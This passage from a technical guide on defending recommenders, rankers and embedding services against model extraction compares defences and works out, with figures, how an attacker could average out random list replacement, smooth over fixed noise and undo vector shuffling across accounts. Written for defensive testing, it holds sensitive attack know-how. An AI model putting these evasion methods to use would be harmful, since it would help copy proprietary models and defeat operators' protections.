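| Top label only, no probabilities | 72.5% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| ModelGuard-S | 71.7% | 74.3% | 75.2% |

ModelGuard-W looked like the best defence until the attacker adapted, and then it gave almost no protection. An operator who had tested only attackers that don't adapt would have chosen it over ModelGuard-S, which gave much better protection against those that do. ModelGuard-S returns the same output for a group of similar predictions, so an attacker can't work out the exact prediction.

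The last column probably overstates what a real attacker could do. To save computing time, Tang and colleagues built the lookup table from probabilities close to the true ones, which an outsider wouldn't know. MAD also fails in the middle column, which doesn't have this problem. The attack there trained a network to undo the defence, using examples from the attacker's own small models. Against ModelGuard-W, the best attack without the lookup table was even simpler, keeping the top label and discarding the probabilities.

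Rankers return no probabilities, so these attacks don't carry over directly. The operator has to work out how an attacker who knew about each defence would adapt. Against short lists, the attacker would send more requests. Against GRO, they might train the copy with another loss, or train it only on which items appear in the list and ignore their order. Zhang, Chen and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about GRO.

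*ADAGE* includes tests of this kind. Its defence divides the network into clusters and adds more noise to the answers an account receives as that account's queries cover more clusters. In one test, this cut a copy's accuracy from 87.3% to 32.0%. When the attacker knew the clusters and kept most queries within one of them, the copy's accuracy rose to 55.2%. The defence still reduced accuracy in that case, but 55.2% is the figure to plan around.

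*ADAGE* also tested an attacker who repeated every query and averaged the answers. Up to 200 repeats helped little. The copies improved with 1,000 repeats, but even with 2,000 their accuracy was about 14% lower than without the defence. Random replacement in a recommendation list is much easier to average out.

### Undoing random replacement

Zhao and colleagues tested random replacement only against attackers who treated every listed item as a real recommendation. Suppose a recommender replaces 10% of a 100-item list with random products, chosen anew for each request. An attacker could try to filter them out by sending the same history three times and keeping only the items that appear in at least two lists.

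A genuine item has a 0.9 chance of surviving in each list, so the chance that the attacker keeps it is:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

A random product has to turn up twice to get through. In a catalogue of 54,542, each of the 54,442 products that don't belong on the list has about a 10 in 54,542 chance of appearing in any one list. The average number that appear at least twice is:

54,442 × 3 × (10 / 54,542)² ≈ 0.006

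The attacker therefore recovers about 97 of the 100 genuine items and lets in one random product for every 180 or so histories. Other numbers of requests give:

| Requests per history | Attacker keeps items seen in | Genuine items kept | Random items let in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the single list | 90 | 10 |
| 2 | both lists | 81 | 0.002 |
| 3 | at least two lists | 97.2 | 0.006 |
| 5 | at least two lists | 99.95 | 0.02 |

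If the recommender leaves the genuine items in their usual positions, the attacker recovers their order as well.

The defence still triples the number of requests an attacker needs. Copying the Beauty recommender took 250,000 requests and would take 750,000 with the defence. At 100 requests a day per account, the attacker would need 250 accounts for a month instead of 84. An attacker could also use the 750,000 requests on different histories and train on the noisy lists. The operator should test both approaches, because wider coverage might improve the copy more than clean lists would.

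### Fixing the noise

The operator can stop this averaging by making the replacements depend on a secret key and the history, so that the same history always gets the same altered list. Tang and colleagues similarly point out that a classifier gives away information if it answers the same query differently at different times. The operator therefore shouldn't change the key each time they retrain the ranker, since an attacker could compare the lists from before and after.

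This consistency can keep a product hidden from a user across visits. With fresh replacements, a product that is missing from one visit will probably be there on the next, and the chance that it is missing from both is only 1%. With fixed replacements, the chance of missing it on both visits stays at 10%, and the user won't see a missing product until their history changes.

Fixed noise also fails if the attacker can change the history without changing the recommendations much. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes a smoothing attack on classifiers that averages the answers to several slightly altered inputs. Against a recommender, the attacker might send the original history and two versions with a different first item. Suppose that, without the defence, each altered version would return 95 of the same 100 items, and that the defence replaces items independently in each list. Keeping the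 items that appear at least twice would then recover about 95 genuine items. The operator can measure the overlap by changing early items in test histories with the defence turned off.

Image services have tried to block this. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022) describes a defence that returns random noise when a new answer would be too similar to an earlier one. This would be a bad fit for recommenders, because an honest customer's successive histories are also very similar. The operator could instead hide a different fixed set of products from each account. The attacker would then need to compare several accounts, but each customer would never see some of the products.

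### Measuring what users lose

A defence's success against the copy means little unless the operator also measures how much it worsens results for users, and the fairest comparison is between defences that worsen them equally. If random replacement lowers recall by two points, the operator should compare it with the list limit or GRO setting that also lowers recall by two points. Tang and colleagues took this approach for most of their defences by limiting how much the probabilities could change. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) warns that defences designed to mislead a copy can also need more computing and careful tuning, so the comparison should include both.

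An average can hide a large loss for a few users. *ADAGE*'s defence had little effect on users whose queries stayed within a few clusters, but it deliberately gives worse answers to anyone whose queries span many. In a shop, this could affect someone buying presents or a family sharing an account. The operator should report results separately for new users, users with unusually varied histories and users who like rare products.

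A company that sells embeddings doesn't know what its customers do with them, so to test a defence it has to use the embeddings as a customer might. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* does this by training a small two-layer model on the vectors altered by the defence and measuring how well it classifies images. A company whose customers build search engines should measure retrieval instead.

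### Choosing tests and defences for each kind of provider

Limits on copying protect a public search engine less than they protect a recommender whose lists an attacker needs, because outsiders can partly attack the search engine using public models.

A company that sells rankings or embeddings knows who its customers are, but often gives them more information, such as scores or vectors. It can leave out the scores if customers need only the order. It can also transform vectors differently for each account, so that an attacker can't simply combine them across accounts. *ADAGE* tested this by shuffling the numbers in each vector, which lowered its simulated customers' accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points. Searches within one account would be unaffected, because shuffling all its vectors in the same way doesn't change how similar they are to each other.

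Shuffling alone is weak protection, however. Without added noise, an attacker could send the same text from two accounts and match up the numbers, since both vectors would contain the same values in a different order. A secret rotation of the vectors would also preserve their similarities, but undoing it would take only about as many shared texts as each vector has numbers, which is still easy for a vector of 768 numbers.

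A provider that uses a watermark can test for it in the copies from step 2 and in the ranker trained without the target's lists. The test should not find the watermark in that ranker.

| Provider | Tests to run first | Defences that fit | Defences to rely on less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public search engine | A public surrogate that has sent no queries; the query pasted into the page; inserted sentences; attacks on both the retriever and the reranker | Spam and fluency filters used together; training on several kinds of edit; a reranker that differs from the retriever; a delay before edits affect rankings | Short result pages and rate limits, which mostly raise the attacker's costs; random results, which readers can spot |
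| Recommender for signed-in users | Random histories, histories that follow the recommendations, and a mixture; repeated and slightly altered histories; many accounts; fake users with and without a copy | A limit on the total list length; limits on new accounts and cleared histories; a strict filter on training data | Fresh random replacement; GRO, unless it beats a shorter list at the same cost to users; a watermark, which can only help afterwards |
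| Paid ranking or embedding interface | Copies trained with and without the scores; several accounts sending some of the same texts; a simulated customer who uses the altered output | Order without scores where customers accept it; identity checks and spending limits; contract terms and request logs; a watermark for each customer | Small amounts of random noise; shuffled vectors without any other protection |
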